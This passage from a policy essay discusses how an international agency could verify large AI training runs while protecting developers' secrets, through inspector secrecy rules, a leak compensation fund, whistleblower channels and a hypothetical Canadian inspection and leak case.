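The imaginary developer from earlier ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors assumed 50% utilisation, they would calculate that its declared 3.1 × 10^26 operations needed only about 173 million chip-hours. The other 43 million would look like a secret run, even if the developer had reported honestly and had reached only 40% utilisation.

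Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer become more efficient, perhaps in return for payment. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which competitors might resent. It seems simpler to let two inspectors read the exact utilisation on site and tell the agency only whether the hours add up. A substitute, such as the gas measurements at Resende, is useful only if inspectors can use it to answer their question, and they can't do that with the assumed figure.

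| Information | Where it stays | Who reads it | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, computation and dates, in ranges | Agency | Staff who need it, and national experts with a specific doubt | Three years after filing, unless the reviewer extends it |
| Site address and security details | Agency holds the address, developer the rest | Inspectors and the staff who send them | When the data centre closes |
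| Exact logs, code and architecture | Developer, with a fingerprint at the agency | Named inspectors, on site | Developer may delete them after ten years |
| Records of dangerous test results | Developer, with a summary at the agency | Inspectors with permission for that case | When nobody can use the model or a close successor |

### Rules for staff

OPCW staff promise to keep secrets for five years after leaving, which is longer than most training secrets would last. The greater danger is that an inspector could join a competitor soon after reading a developer's logs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think only a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. The agency would have to hire from this small group, and many of its staff would return to AI companies when they left.

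Anyone who had read a developer's exact logs could agree not to work for its competitors for a year after leaving the agency, in return for full pay. If ten such people left each year and each earned $300,000, this would cost $3 million a year. Some courts refuse to enforce agreements that keep people from taking a job, so the simplest sanction would be to stop the payments. But a rich competitor could easily make up the lost salary, so the agency should also tell the affected developers if a former inspector joins one of their competitors.

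Strict terms would make hiring harder. Wasil and colleagues cite a 1946 American report on international control of atomic energy, which warned that few good people would want a job of only "prohibiting, detecting, and suppressing". They suggest that an AI agency may need a more inspiring purpose to attract technical talent. The agency could offer safety research alongside inspections, as long as researchers couldn't read the training-run reports.

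National laws would deter serious leaks better than the loss of salary would. Scher and colleagues write that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but the IAEA's public rules don't establish any, and Germany tried and failed to add a similar idea to the Additional Protocol. An AI treaty could revive that idea by requiring each member to make it a crime to disclose the agency's secrets or try to sell them, wherever this happened. The country where the suspect lived would have to prosecute the suspect or hand them over.

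A government might misuse such a law against an inspector who had found something embarrassing. To guard against this, three judges from uninvolved countries could decide within 30 days whether to lift the inspector's immunity. They should be able to lift it without waiting for proof of damage, which the OPCW's Director-General has to do.

Staff also need a lawful way to challenge an agency report they think is wrong, as the Douma case showed. Scher and colleagues' draft protects people who reveal violations by providing secure channels and asylum, banning retaliation, and making secrecy contracts unenforceable against those disclosures. But it doesn't clearly protect an inspector who thinks the agency has wrongly accused a country, because that inspector is reporting a mistake rather than a violation.

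The agency could offer an outside review to an inspector who objects to a conclusion, as the OPCW could have done over Douma. Two experts with security clearances would answer the inspector in writing within 30 days and tell the members whether the objection had merit. Two more people would then see the confidential material, and some conclusions would be delayed, but this would be safer than giving the inspector no way to have the objection reviewed.

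### Who pays for a leak

The OPCW isn't liable when its staff leak a company's secrets, so it has little financial reason to prevent leaks. An AI agency could instead compensate developers for leaks from a fund that member states pay for. If developers had to pay for the fund, they would be paying to cover a risk that the treaty had created.

Suppose developers filed 30 reports a year, each with a one-in-200 chance of a leak, and the fund paid up to $50 million for each leak. The fund's expected cost would be at most $7.5 million a year, or $250,000 per report. That $250,000 would be less than 0.1% of the $432 million that the imaginary developer spent on its chips for one run. No agency has held such reports, so the real chance of a leak could be much higher or lower.

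A single intruder could steal all 30 reports, though, and the claims might then reach $1.5 billion. Private insurers could share this risk, but they would probably want a limit on their total payout. States would have to promise to cover the rest or tell companies in advance that the fund might pay only part of their losses.

The company should be able to bring a claim itself, without first persuading its government. Otherwise it could lose its remedy because its government wants to avoid a quarrel with another member. Governments may object that this gives private companies rights under a treaty between states. Some claims will be weak, but perhaps only a dozen or so developers would be able to bring them.

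It is harder to prove that the agency was the source of a leak, because developers also lose secrets through departing employees and published papers. A claimant should therefore have to show that the leaked information matches something the agency or its inspectors had seen. The agency would then have to produce its access records and show that another source was more likely. This procedure borrows from the American law on chemical inspections. Neutral experts could estimate the loss and reduce the compensation if the company had been careless.

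### Would secrecy help developers cheat?

A developer could abuse these rules by declaring the logs of a forbidden run too sensitive to show, or by threatening employees who spoke to inspectors. The public couldn't tell whether the agency had missed something or had kept quiet to avoid a dispute with a powerful member.

The rules would keep information from competitors but not from inspectors, so a developer couldn't use classification to justify hiding the logs. The developer's employees are another check. If 300 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be about 95%. If 20 knew, the chance would be about 18%. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

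They also suggest a way to hide a whistleblower's identity. The developer would regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by inspectors, so that the developer's managers couldn't tell which of them had reported something. What an employee said there would stay private.

The objection is stronger in the public's case, because outsiders would have to rely on conclusions they couldn't test. Krawec proposes a public database of news reports, research papers, patents and shipping records about AI. Researchers could use it to look for projects missing from the agency's conclusions without seeing any confidential reports. The agency should also be able to warn the public about a dangerous model, but without describing how to build it. Except in an emergency, the developer could have 48 hours to point out details the warning didn't need.

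### Would rival states believe the promise?

China and the United States could each reasonably suspect that staff from the other country would report to their own government, and no oath of secrecy will remove that suspicion. If Iran really obtained the IAEA's internal papers, a determined government can read an agency's secrets for years without anyone noticing.

The proposed rules rely less on trust, because the agency never holds the most valuable material. A spy in its archive would find ranges and fingerprints, but no code, exact utilisation figures or model. An inspector could still leak secrets, but only from the one developer whose logs they had seen. States may accept a risk of this size even if they don't believe every promise.

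According to Baker and colleagues, avoiding leaks that create serious security risks has been politically crucial for verification, and protecting trade secrets has been less important. A government might therefore accept some commercial risk but still refuse access to a data centre that also does military work. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at such sites. This might persuade a nervous government to agree, but it would also make a forbidden run easier to hide in a military building.

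Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* instead describes countries building the most capable AI together, through a project that would have a monopoly. Its members would have fewer separate secrets to report, but they would have to agree on who controlled the model, which may require even more trust.

Governments could start by reporting only sites and approximate numbers of chips. Rival governments can already estimate much of this from satellite images and power use, so a leak would do little harm. Scher and colleagues also want confidence-building and transparency to come before the full treaty. Several years without a known leak would give governments some reason, though a weak one, to file more detailed reports.

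### One report, from filing to a suspected leak

Suppose the imaginary developer is in Canada, and a treaty requires reports on runs above 10^26 operations. On 1 February 2028, the developer files a report through the Canadian government. The report gives the site's address, the number of chips (50,000 to 200,000), the number of operations (10^26 to 10^27), and the training dates (the first and second quarters). The developer also files a fingerprint of its code and architecture. It asks for the dates to be classified at a higher level, because a competitor could use them to time a launch. The reviewer grants the higher classification until the model is released.

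Training lasts from 1 March to 29 May. In June, two inspectors visit the site and read the logs with the developer's staff present. They find 216 million chip-hours and 40% utilisation, and check the total against the model's size and the amount of training data. They tell the agency only that the declared work accounts for the chips' time. The logs stay at the site, sealed by both sides, and the agency receives a fingerprint of them.

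Another government, which supports a competing developer, suspects a second run. Its two experts read the file in the agency's reading room, where they see the ranges and the inspectors' finding but not the 40% figure. They aren't satisfied, so two different inspectors repeat the check and reach the same conclusion, which brings the number of inspectors who know the figure to four.

The developer launches its model in August and announces that it used 3.1 × 10^26 operations. In October, the competitor tells investors that it will soon match the Canadian company's 40% utilisation. The developer complains directly to the agency's investigators.

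The agency's archive never contained the figure, so the investigators can rule out a theft from it. They still have to consider a leak by one of the four inspectors or the developer's employees, as well as an innocent explanation. The competitor could have estimated 100,000 chips from the site's power use and seen roughly when that use rose and fell. With the announced total, it could then have calculated the 40%. If the investigators find nothing more, they should conclude that there is no good evidence of a breach, and the fund should pay nothing.

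Suppose one of the inspectors left the agency in August and joined the competitor in September. The agency stops his salary and warns the developer. The judges lift his immunity within 30 days, and the police find an email in which he gave his new employer the figure and explained how the Canadian engineers had reached it. The explanation is much more useful than the figure alone, and the competitor couldn't have worked it out from the power use.

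A prosecutor can charge the inspector, and the developer can claim from the fund. The experts think the competitor would have found the same improvements within about six months, so they count only the sales the developer lost in that time. They put the loss at $12 million. The fund pays in March 2029, when the competitor may already be using the improvements in its next run.
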